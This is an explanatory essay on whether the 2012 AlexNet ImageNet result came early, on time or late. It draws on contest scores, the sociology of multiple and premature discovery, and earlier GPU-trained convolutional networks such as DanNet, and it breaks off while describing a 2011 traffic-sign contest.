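# Was the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough overdue or premature?

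## What happened at the ImageNet contest in 2012, and why is its timing disputed?

AlexNet is a computer program that names the main object in a photograph. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. In autumn 2012 it won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly image-recognition contest, by about eleven percentage points. AlexNet was a neural network, a kind of system that most computer vision specialists had stopped taking seriously. Two years later, almost every team in the contest used one.

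Nobody disputes the result, but accounts differ on whether it came late, on time or early. The Toronto team later described the change that the result set off as overdue. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, says that several necessary things had only just come together. One can also argue that the result came early, because a very small team did an unusual piece of engineering. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how the team's network worked and what it scored.

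### How a neural network learns to recognise images

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. In most of AlexNet that function is max(0, x), which changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums as they are. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, and the last produces a probability for each possible label. A network with several layers in between is a deep neural network, and deep learning means training such networks.

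Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start as random numbers. The training program feeds in a labelled photograph, say of a leopard, and computes an error E, which is large if the network gave "leopard" a low probability. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how a small change in that weight would change the error. Suppose that a weight w in an early layer affects a neuron's output h, that h affects the final output y, and that y determines the error. By the chain rule of calculus,

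∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w

The first two factors are the same for every weight that feeds into that neuron, so the algorithm computes them once and reuses them. It works backwards from the last layer and finds the slope of the error for all the weights in a single sweep. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to more photographs. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986, although they were not the first to find the basic idea, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

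AlexNet takes in patches of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers, and its first layer has 290,400 neurons. Connecting every neuron to every input would take nearly 44 billion weights. A convolutional layer needs far fewer because each neuron receives only a small window of the image, 11 by 11 pixels in AlexNet's first layer, and all the neurons that respond to the same pattern share one set of 363 weights (11 × 11 × 3), known as a filter. The network slides each filter across the image and records how well each place matches the pattern. With 96 filters, the first layer needs fewer than 35,000 filter weights. This design assumes that an edge or a patch of fur is worth detecting in the same way wherever it appears. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

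The computer scientist Yann LeCun had combined convolutional networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits more than twenty years before the 2012 contest, and by the mid-1990s banks were using his system to process cheques.

The arithmetic is simple but there is a great deal of it, which suits a graphics processing unit (GPU). A GPU is a chip for video games that does many simple calculations at once, because different parts of the chip can draw different parts of the screen. It can also compute thousands of a convolutional layer's sums at once, because the sum for one filter at one position does not depend on the sum at any other position. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, had opened its chips to uses beyond graphics in 2006–2007 with a programming system called CUDA. Nvidia's *AI Opener* reports a conversation in which Sutskever called ImageNet and a convolutional network "a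 great fit for GPUs".

### The contest before AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of some 14 million photographs, sorted under about 22,000 nouns, which Li's group released in 2009. From 2010 the group ran a contest on a smaller part of it. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the contest workshop slides by Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), lists 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, with 732 to 1,300 images in each. Teams trained their systems on these images and then labelled 100,000 more, whose correct labels the organisers withheld.

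A system could offer five labels for each test photograph. The main measure, top-5 error, is the share of photographs for which the correct label is not among the five. ImageNet's 2011 rules allowed five labels because a photograph may show several objects while only one counts as the answer, and a system should not lose marks for naming another object that is there. Five random guesses would all be wrong 99.5% of the time.

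In 2010 a joint team from the electronics company NEC, the University of Illinois and Rutgers won with an error of 28.2%, according to ImageNet's results table for that year. In 2011 Xerox Research Centre Europe won with 25.8%, according to the organisers' retrospective, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Both teams used what was then the standard approach in computer vision. Researchers designed procedures for summarising small patches of an image, for instance by the directions of the edges in them, and a comparatively simple learning algorithm, the support vector machine, learned to tell the categories apart from those summaries. Most of the knowledge about vision was in the procedures people had designed.

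By 2012 this approach had stopped improving, at least on this test. A University of Tokyo team called ISI came second with 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Oxford followed with 27.0%, and a joint entry from Xerox and the French institute INRIA had 27.1%. All three teams used Fisher vectors, a family of hand-designed summaries, and finished within one percentage point of one another. The comparison between years is not exact, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still treat the results as comparable, since the scale of the task stayed the same.

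### What AlexNet was and what it scored

AlexNet, which the team entered as SuperVision, has eight layers of learned weights, five convolutional and three fully connected, and 60 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that training went through the 1.2 million images about ninety times and took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards for gaming. Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum, adds in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025) that the machine was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, and that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network.

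Writers quote at least three different scores for this system, and the differences matter to any claim about how large the jump was.

| System | Top-5 error | Lead over the 2012 runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 (NEC and partners) | 28.2% | – |
| Winner, 2011 (Xerox) | 25.8% | – |
| Runner-up, 2012 (ISI, Tokyo) | 26.2% | – |
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2% | 8.0 points |
| AlexNet, five networks averaged | 16.4% | 9.8 points |
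| AlexNet, seven networks averaged, two with extra data | 15.3% | 10.9 points |

The paper describes only the single network in detail. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks removes some of their individual mistakes and lowers the error to 16.4%. For the headline figure of 15.3%, the team added two more networks. It first trained these on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then adjusted them to the contest's 1,000 categories. The paper calls these two networks "pre-trained", but they learned from labelled images throughout. In most work of 2006–2012, pretraining meant setting the initial weights layer by layer without labels, which the Toronto team did not do.

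ImageNet's official table for 2012 lists the 15.3% and 16.4% entries separately and shows that the 15.3% entry used extra data. The 16.4% entry is therefore the fairer one to compare with ISI's 26.2%, which makes the lead just under ten points rather than eleven. The single network would still have won by eight points.

Chance cannot explain a gap of this size. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images at least 20,000 times to estimate how much each score could vary by chance, and their 99.9% intervals run from 16.0% to 16.8% for the five-network entry and from 25.7% to 26.7% for ISI. The change of categories cannot explain the gap either. On the 2010 test set, whose answers were by then public, one AlexNet network made 17.0% errors, against 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published since. In ImageNet's later analysis of the 2012 entries, AlexNet beat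 ISI in nearly all categories, so the lead did not come from a few easy kinds of object.

### Overdue, timely or early

The word "overdue" comes from the winners, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who wrote in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper that SuperVision had "triggered an overdue paradigm shift in computer vision". They blamed the delay on most vision researchers' belief that people had to design a vision system carefully by hand, and that a network would never learn to classify natural photographs merely from examples and labels. They recalled that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

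Yet the same prologue explains that the networks of the 1980s had disappointed because they needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and the epilogue calls Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient". If an essential ingredient was missing until 2009, AlexNet cannot have been overdue by much in 2012. The two claims are consistent because "overdue" in the original sentence describes the change of mind, not the network, though people who repeat the phrase often drop this distinction. The verdict also comes from people the field had long ignored, who had some reason to remember the resistance vividly.

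In a September 2024 interview at the Computer History Museum, quoted by Understanding AI, Li said that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time" in AlexNet: neural networks, big data in the form of ImageNet, and GPU computing. Hsu similarly writes that by 2012 "the time was ripe". In their view, the result came roughly as soon as it could. Li has a stake too, since ImageNet is Li's own work, but the dates lend the account some support, because at the time of the contest CUDA was about five years old and ImageNet was three.

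The convergence story doesn't establish how long all the elements had been available before anyone combined them. The contest had already run twice, on about the same number of images, with no deep neural network among the entries. So the result may have been possible in 2011 or even 2010. Whether a lag of one or two years counts as "overdue" is partly a matter of taste. A lag of ten years would more clearly count, but only the history of the data, the chips and the training methods can show whether there was one.

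The argument that the breakthrough came early starts with how few people were involved. Krizhevsky had written his own GPU code for convolutional networks, at first for a much smaller set of images, and then extended it to run on two GPUs together. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky had a rare ability to get the most out of GPUs, and Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet. One might argue that without the two of them the field would have waited several more years, though it is hard to find a named author who defends this view outright.

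AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* comes closest to measuring how many years of ordinary progress AlexNet delivered at once. It is a case study from a research group that was looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Between 2010 and 2011, the winning error fell by 2.4 points. AlexNet's error of 16.4% was 9.4 points below the 2011 winner's, or about four years of progress at that pace. It arrived after one year, so it was three years ahead of the trend. Assuming instead that the logarithm of the error falls steadily puts AlexNet four years ahead, and using the reciprocal of the error puts it six years ahead.

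These numbers are fragile. The trend consists of two contests, and AI Impacts itself calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". Measured from the 2011 winner to the 2012 runner-up, the trend shows no progress, so the jump could not be converted into a finite number of years. A worse problem is that the trend comes from methods using hand-designed features, which AlexNet did not use. A sudden jump above that trend could mean that the new method arrived ahead of its time or that it had been workable for years and nobody had entered it, so its size is not evidence for either.

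### Achieving the result and convincing the field

Much of the dispute comes from treating two events as one. The first is when a capable group, with the data and chips it could get, became able to train a network that clearly beat hand-designed features on varied photographs. That depends on data, computing power and technique. The second is when computer vision researchers accepted that neural networks were the better method and changed their own work, which also depends on what they already believe and which tests they respect.

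Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland built DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs. In 2011, the year before AlexNet, it won four image-recognition contests. Hsu notes that these wins, on smaller datasets, did not change the field.

Even AlexNet did not persuade everyone at once. Krizhevsky presented it in October 2012 at a conference in Florence, where LeCun called it an "unequivocal turning point" in the history of computer vision. By Hsu's account, many experienced researchers in the room were not convinced. The organisers showed strikingly little excitement in their slides for the workshop that month. Under promising techniques, they listed one winning method for each year of the contest, with convolutional networks third, and they later asked whether to hold a contest in 2013 at all.

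Twenty-four teams entered the 2013 contest, more than in the three previous years together, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The best error on the supplied data fell to 11.7% that year and to 6.7% in 2014, when almost every team used them. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it was down to 2.25% by 2017, against roughly 5% for a trained human, and the organisers retired the classification contest. The field changed its mind between one and two years after the Florence meeting, which is quick for a community that had recently been rejecting such papers.

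ImageNet had a part in both events, which helps explain why they are so easy to confuse. Its training images made a network of AlexNet's size worth building. The contest kept its test answers hidden, and established rivals had tuned their own methods for the same test, so the result was very hard to dismiss. Without the contest, an equally accurate network might have met the same reception as DanNet in 2011.

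## How can one tell an overdue discovery from a premature one?

Sociologists of science had argued about badly timed discoveries for decades before 2012, mostly using cases from genetics and chemistry. They call a discovery premature if its field cannot yet connect it to accepted knowledge or make use of it, and overdue, or postmature, if people could have made, understood and appreciated it well before they did. Whether someone else would soon have made it is a separate question. An outcome is overdetermined if several separate routes would each have led to it at about the same time, and contingent if it depended on particular people or events and could easily have come much later or in a different way.

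### Are discoveries inevitable?

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Sociologists call this multiple discovery. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, Ogburn (1923) argued that the existing stock of knowledge and tools strongly affects how often new inventions appear, and that this stock grows like money at compound interest. If so, once the parts of an invention are available, someone will combine them, and it matters little who does. Fei-Fei Li's convergence account of AlexNet is an argument of this kind.

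The sociologist Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, went further and held that every discovery is in principle a multiple. On this view, the discoveries that need special explanation are those made only once. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death. Other scientists made the same discoveries without him, so his genius cannot have been necessary for them.

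The hypothesis is hard to refute, because publication usually stops rivals from finishing the same work. A defender can always say that someone else would have made the same discovery if the news had travelled more slowly. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". The hypothesis also doesn't specify when a discovery would be made. Hardly anyone doubts that computer vision researchers would eventually have adopted neural networks, and the dispute about AlexNet is over a difference of a few years.

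### Premature discoveries

The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent proposed in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972) that a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. This criterion isn't circular, whereas calling a neglected discovery "ahead of its time" may only restate that people neglected it.

Stent's main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 proof that genes are made of DNA. Avery's group took DNA from a dangerous strain of pneumonia bacteria and added it to a harmless mutant strain, and some of the mutants regained the ability to cause disease. Geneticists knew of the result but did very little with it. In the proceedings of a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave it more than a passing mention. Chemists had long believed that DNA repeated the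 same four units in the same order, in which case it could carry no more information than starch.

By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had found that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between organisms. Two years later Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that a virus puts at least 80% of its DNA into the bacterium it infects and leaves at least 80% of its protein outside. Geneticists changed their minds almost at once. Yet up to a fifth of the protein could have gone in, so the experiment was hardly cleaner than Avery's. The main change since 1944 was in what geneticists already believed about DNA.

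Neglect of this kind can be reasonable. The chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solids in 1914–1916, and colleagues dismissed it because it conflicted with what they had just learned about electrical forces. The theory was right, but Polanyi still thought the rejection was unavoidable, because a field that chased every anomaly would get nowhere. The book *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* reports that Stent also thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims.

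Joshua Lederberg, another geneticist, disagreed about Avery in his *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*, which *Scientific American* did not publish but the National Library of Medicine holds. Lederberg had personal grounds for objecting, because he had read Avery's paper soon after it appeared and, within two years, had done important work on bacterial heredity that it helped to inspire. Evidently, a few people in a field can use a result even when most of the field cannot.

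AlexNet is a poor candidate for prematurity by Stent's criterion, because most teams in the next year's contest built on the same kind of network. DanNet's cool reception in 2011 is a less clear case. It would count as prematurity if vision researchers had no way to connect the result to what they knew, but not if they had overlooked it or doubted that it would work on larger image collections. The argument that AlexNet came early because Krizhevsky and Sutskever were unusual people is a claim that the result was contingent, which has little to do with prematurity in Stent's sense.

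### Overdue discoveries

*Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) sets three conditions for calling a discovery postmature, or overdue. It must be clear in hindsight that scientists could have made the discovery earlier with the methods of the time, understood it, and appreciated its implications.

The evidence for postmaturity is weaker than the evidence for prematurity. Historians can look up how geneticists received Avery's paper, but they can only guess how geneticists would have received an experiment that no one had done. Zuckerman, a sociologist, and Lederberg accept this and call postmaturity a matter of "retrospective conjecture".

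Their test case was Lederberg's own discovery, made with Edward Tatum in 1946, that bacteria can exchange genes in a kind of sexual reproduction. They say the discovery became technically feasible 38 years earlier, in 1908, when Browning used drug resistance to pick out particular bacteria, much as the 1946 experiment picked out bacteria by their nutritional needs. In the 1870s Ferdinand Cohn had classed bacteria as "fission fungi", which reproduce only by dividing. Then Robert Koch's methods for growing pure cultures made bacteriologists suspect that any variation they saw was contamination. Bacteriologists mostly studied disease, and geneticists preferred larger organisms whose offspring they could easily inspect, so neither field treated the question as its own.

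Lederberg was a medical student at the time and did not need a publishable thesis, so a failed long shot would have done him little harm. Tatum was well established and could spare some laboratory time. The discovery was both badly overdue and rather contingent, since few people were in a position to take the risk.

Lederberg's judgment calls for some caution because he was assessing the timing of his own work, much as the Toronto team later did, although he and his co-author checked recollections against documents from the time. A more serious problem is that only about 5% of strains of the bacterium *E. coli* exchange genes detectably with the techniques of 1946. Someone who had tried in 1910 would probably have picked the wrong strain and found nothing, as Browning did with a different organism. An experiment can therefore be technically achievable but unlikely to work if tried. This matters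 for neural networks, which often failed for people who did not know the right settings.

Prejudice is one cause of delay, but a discovery can also be late because the people who could make it are working on other problems. The chemist Linus Pauling said he could have found the alpha helix, a basic structure in proteins, eleven years sooner, "after a few hours of work". He had been busy with problems that seemed more important. In computer vision too, people who could have trained a large network on photographs may have been doing something else.

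### How much luck do multiple discoveries leave?

A little probability theory shows how easily a field could miss a discovery that several people might have made. Suppose that n groups try to solve a problem in a given period, and that each independently has a small chance p of succeeding. The expected number of successes is m = np. The chance that every group fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−m) when p is small. With 100 groups and a 1% chance each, the exact figure is 36.6%, and e^(−1) is 36.8%. The chance of exactly k successes follows the Poisson distribution:

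P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

| Expected successes, m | None | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

At m = 1, about a quarter of problems produce a multiple discovery, but more than a third go unsolved in the period. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with luck playing a large part in whether a problem gets solved. A discovery becomes nearly certain only when m reaches about three.

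Historical lists leave out discoveries that nobody made, but one can still estimate m from them. Under the formula, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is m/3, so a list with one triple for every three doubles implies that m = 1. In 1978, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the distribution to Merton's list and to Ogburn and Thomas's, and found that it accounted for almost all the variation in how many discoverers each case had. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own papers, he puts the implied chance of no discoverer at "over one third", which means m was below about 1.1. He concluded that luck plays too large a part for either the inevitability theory or the "great genius" theory to hold.

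The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that each success should lower the chance of the next, because other groups stop once they hear of the discovery. They replaced the simple Poisson model with a "contagious" version that allows for this. Simonton answered that the effect in the historical lists was small and, if anything, one success made another slightly more likely. With an effect this small, the two models give nearly the same predictions.

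In Simonton's later computer simulations, several different models of discovery reproduced the same mix of doubles, triples and so on, but gave different estimates of how many discoveries nobody made. The "over one third" figure is therefore an extrapolation from the cases on record, and those cases cannot show whether it is correct.

The fit is now also in doubt. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four sets of multiples, including Merton's 264 cases and 1,434 that Simonton had collected. All four had more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts, and they concluded that multiples are not independent events. An alternative explanation is that m varies, because some problems attract many researchers and others almost none. This variation raises the average chance that nobody makes the discovery. If half of all problems have m = 0.2 and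 half have m = 1.8, the average m is still 1, but that chance rises from 37% to 49%.

Li and colleagues nevertheless take their results to support Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable. That does not follow, because their data cover only discoveries that somebody made, and an excess of crowded problems does not show that the neglected ones would have been solved.

### Groups that are not independent

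The e^(−m) formula assumes that groups succeed or fail independently, which is not true of groups that share people, code or ideas. Suppose that three independent groups each have an 80% chance of success. The chance that all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that all three need the same piece of software, that there was only an even chance of anyone writing it, and that each group's 80% chance applies only if it exists. The chance that all fail is then slightly over 50%. If all three succeeded, a historian might well draw the same conclusion in both cases.

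Some of the speech-recognition groups of 2009–2012 had people in common with Hinton's laboratory. How much this matters depends on which change to history one imagines. If Hinton had never worked on neural networks, both their success and AlexNet might never have happened. The connection matters much less if one imagines only that Krizhevsky did not enter the 2012 contest, because the groups would already have learned what they did from Toronto.

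Historians also count rather different results as the same discovery. Stent points out that Merton's own studies found multiples are rarely identical on close inspection. Li and colleagues treat two influential papers as a multiple if both displaced the same earlier work, which they infer from later citations. By this measure, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix of DNA forms a multiple with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling in the same volume of *Nature*. But the papers were not independent, because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data, and only Watson and Crick's paper explained how the two strands pair up. Stent, who knew many of the people involved, thought that without Watson and Crick the structure would have been worked out piece by piece over months or years, amid several wrong proposals. An image-recognition breakthrough could also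 have arrived piecemeal, with a modest gain one year and another the next.

Failed attempts rarely leave a record, which can make a problem look easier or harder than it was. If ten capable groups tried and one succeeded, the problem was hard and the success partly lucky, but if only one group tried, the problem may have been easy and neglected. Histories record a single discovery in both cases. Other groups may also have been close to success and stopped when they heard the news, which makes a discovery look more contingent than it was.

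### How long a replacement takes

More systematic counts suggest that most research has no second team close to the same result. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of these counts. In a database of nearly all the protein structures biologists work out, 2.9% involved more than one team at about the same time. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

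Clancy converts such rates into waiting times. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is q each year, the chance that nobody makes it within T years is (1 − q)^T. At 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after twenty years is 54–67%, and at 10% a year it is 12%. This holds only if q stays constant, which is doubtful in a field where chips and datasets are improving quickly.

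The Cold War provides a rough check, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked for decades with limited contact. The American Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. He later learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that type. This is only one anecdote, though, and more important discoveries do seem to have more people pursuing them. In one dataset, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy therefore expects quick replacement for ideas that look important in advance, and much slower replacement for those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Before 2012, most vision researchers would not have considered a large neural network important, though the much smaller number who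 worked on such networks would have.

### What to ask about 2012

To tell whether AlexNet was overdue, one has to establish when the training methods, the labelled data and the computing power each became sufficient. The network needed all three, so it became feasible only when the last of them arrived, however old its algorithms were. The delay is the time from then until autumn 2012. The result was overdue only if vision researchers would also plausibly have understood and appreciated an earlier success.

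Whether the result was overdetermined depends on how many other groups were independently close to it. A group counts as close if it could already train a deep network on GPUs and had some reason to try one on a large collection of photographs. It counts as independent only if it would have had the necessary skills and ideas without the Toronto entry.

The length of the delay gives some information about how long someone else would have taken to make the discovery. Suppose the field could expect one success a year from the earliest feasible date. The chance of seeing none for ten years would be e^(−10), or about 0.005%, so a ten-year delay would be strong evidence that the true rate was much lower and that someone else might have been slow to succeed. The chance of seeing none for one year would be 37%, so a delay of about a year would reveal very little about the rate, and we would have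 to look at what other groups were doing.

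## What had convolutional networks trained on GPUs achieved before AlexNet?

Researchers at Microsoft were training convolutional networks on graphics cards six years before AlexNet. Groups in Germany, Austria and Switzerland later did the same, and by September 2012 the Swiss group had won four image-recognition contests. The more these earlier networks had achieved, the less of a discovery AlexNet was, and the harder it is to explain why computer vision researchers took notice only in late 2012.

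### From disguised graphics to CUDA

Before 2007, programmers could use a GPU for other work only by writing the calculation as graphics operations. They stored a network's numbers as textures, the surface patterns in video games, and did the arithmetic with pixel shaders, small programs meant for colouring pixels. In *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006) ran a two-layer network this way a little over three times as fast as on an ordinary processor.

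Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, extended the idea to convolutional networks and found a better way to organise the sums. For each position of a filter, their program copies the pixels under the filter into one row of a table. A second table holds the filters' weights, and multiplying the two tables gives the response of every filter at every position. Because a filter's neighbouring positions overlap, a 5 by 5 filter requires up to 25 copies of the same pixel. This wastes memory, but it let the program use existing, very fast routines for multiplying tables.

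The rearrangement made training 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary processor and 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on a GPU. The graphics card therefore added only about a third more speed, a small gain for such awkward programming. According to a summary by the programming site OpenGenus, the tests used handwritten digits and 94 printed characters, with errors below 1.2%. *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units* (Puri, 2007), a patent application now assigned to Microsoft, describes the method.

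CUDA made GPUs much easier to program, and the cards improved too. At the University of Bonn, Uetz and Behnke (2009), in *Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks*, used an Nvidia GTX 285 to train networks 8 to 82 times as fast as on one CPU core, with the largest gains for the largest networks. They thought the usual test datasets were unrealistic, so they cropped 50,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels from ordinary street and indoor photographs. Half showed one of twelve kinds of object, such as a car, a tree or a keyboard, and the rest were random "clutter".

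Their network mislabelled 16.3% of the 10,000 test pictures, while always answering "clutter" would have mislabelled half of them. So three years before AlexNet, a deep network trained by plain backpropagation on a GPU could recognise objects in photographs slightly larger than the ones AlexNet used. It was not strictly convolutional, because each neuron had its own weights, and it received precomputed edge maps as well as colours. It mislabelled only 3.8% of its training pictures, and a gap that wide between training and test error usually means that more labelled examples would help.

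Uetz and Behnke stopped at 50,000 pictures mainly because they ran out of memory. Uncompressed, the pictures took up about 10 gigabytes, and the ImageNet contest's training images would have taken up about 250 in the same format. They planned to keep the files compressed and unpack them during training, so the memory limit was an engineering problem with a known solution.

Their colleagues had a properly convolutional network running by the end of the year. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported speed-ups of 95 to 115 times on the same model of card, even with inputs of 512 by 512 pixels. One training step on such an input took 34 milliseconds instead of 3.75 seconds. They planned to use several GPUs next and train on high-resolution natural images, and they showed a photograph of two computers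 with eight GPUs each. They published this plan, which was broadly the same as AlexNet's, in the year ImageNet was released.

Scherer and Behnke had yet to show that their network learned well. Its error rate was 8.6% on NORB, a collection of stereo photographs of fifty toys in five categories, compared with 2.9% for Uetz and Behnke's network. Scherer and Behnke found it impossible to choose a suitable learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights) for each layer by trial and error, so they used an algorithm that adjusts it automatically.

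Speed-ups of a hundred times should also be treated with some caution, because they depend on how good the program on the ordinary processor was. *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig, 2010) compared a GTX 275 with both a simple program and an optimised one. The GPU was up to 24 times as fast as the simple program but only about 8 times as fast as the optimised one. Its advertised peak speed was 11 times that of the ordinary processor, so a gain of around ten is more believable than a hundred. A tenfold gain would still cut ten weeks of training to one, on a computer that cost about 900 euros.

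Several teams had already written parallel programs for support vector machines, the popular method of the time, but Strigl and colleagues, at the University of Innsbruck, knew of no complete GPU library for convolutional networks. They wrote one, published the code and measured its speed, but reported no new accuracy results.

Groups at Microsoft, Bonn and Innsbruck had each written their own GPU code for convolutional networks, a kind of multiple discovery. Their work wasn't fully independent, since the Bonn and Innsbruck groups both used programming techniques that Simard, one of the Microsoft researchers, had published in 2003. But the GPU implementation evidently did not depend on one unusually gifted programmer.

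### Backpropagation without pretraining

Deep networks were slow to run, and many researchers also doubted that plain backpropagation could train them. The slope of the error for an early layer is a product that includes a factor for each later layer. If each factor is about 0.3, six layers multiply the slope by 0.3⁶, which is less than a thousandth, so the early weights barely change. From 2006, the favoured remedy was pretraining without labels.

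At IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano, Dan Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks really failed without pretraining or only needed more training time. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* describes the networks they trained and tested on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The networks were not convolutional. The best had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and trained for 114 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card. The card was about forty times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months.

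A network of that size could easily memorise 60,000 digits. To prevent this, the program distorted the whole training set afresh before each pass, so the network hardly ever received the same image twice. The program rotated, stretched and slanted the digits, and warped them to imitate the small tremors of a writer's hand. It rotated most digits by up to 15 degrees, but 1s and 7s by only half as much, because a tilted 1 can look like a 7.

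The plain network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The best earlier results were 0.39%, with pretraining, and 0.40%, with a convolutional network. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their record is weak evidence that the plain network was more accurate, because it beat the previous best by only four digits, and a count of 35 errors would typically vary by about six depending on which digits happened to be in the test. It is much better evidence that pretraining was unnecessary, because the plain network only had to do about as well as the others to show that.

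The next year the group moved to convolutional networks, later called DanNet. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the GTX 480 and the GTX 580, the card on which the Toronto team later trained AlexNet. Their program ran 10 to 60 times as fast on these cards as on an ordinary processor. The networks had up to eight hidden layers and used max-pooling, which divides a layer's output into small squares and passes on only the largest value in each, so that a pattern can shift by a pixel or two without changing the result much.

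These networks again reached an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, along with 2.53% on NORB and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories that Krizhevsky had put together in Toronto. All three results matched or narrowly beat the best published ones. The earlier records were 20.40% on CIFAR-10 and Uetz and Behnke's 2.87% on NORB. On NORB, networks that differed only in their random starting weights had error rates from 1.7% to 3.7%. The NORB record also needed a layer of fixed, hand-designed contrast filters, without which the error rate was 4.71%.

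The experiments on CIFAR-10 were a better guide to what was to come, because larger networks and more varied examples both helped. Shifting the training images by up to 5% cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3%, and tripling the number of filters cut it further to 19.5%. The paper concluded that these networks were the best available image recognisers that learn from examples, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size".

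The group's results improved much further when it averaged the outputs of several networks. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (February 2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber trained up to 35 networks per task, often on differently processed versions of the same images. The error fell to 0.23% on MNIST, close to the 0.2% they cite for people. On CIFAR-10, eight networks together had an error of 11.2%, clearly better than the previous record of 18.5%.

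The same report describes a much bigger task, recognizing 3,755 different handwritten Chinese characters, with about 939,000 training images. One pass through the images took 3.4 hours on a GPU, and the full training would have taken more than a year without one. The network's error rate was 6.5%, compared with 10.0% for the best earlier method. It worked directly from the pixels, while all the earlier methods first extracted hand-designed features.

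### Four contest wins

DanNet also won contests, two in 2011 and two in 2012. The best documented is the traffic-sign contest of August 2011. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), written by the contest's organisers, describes 51,840 images of German road signs in 43 categories, taken from about ten hours of video filmed while driving. Each physical sign appears in thirty frames, so there were only about 1,700 different signs. More than twenty teams entered an online round, and a final followed at a conference in California.

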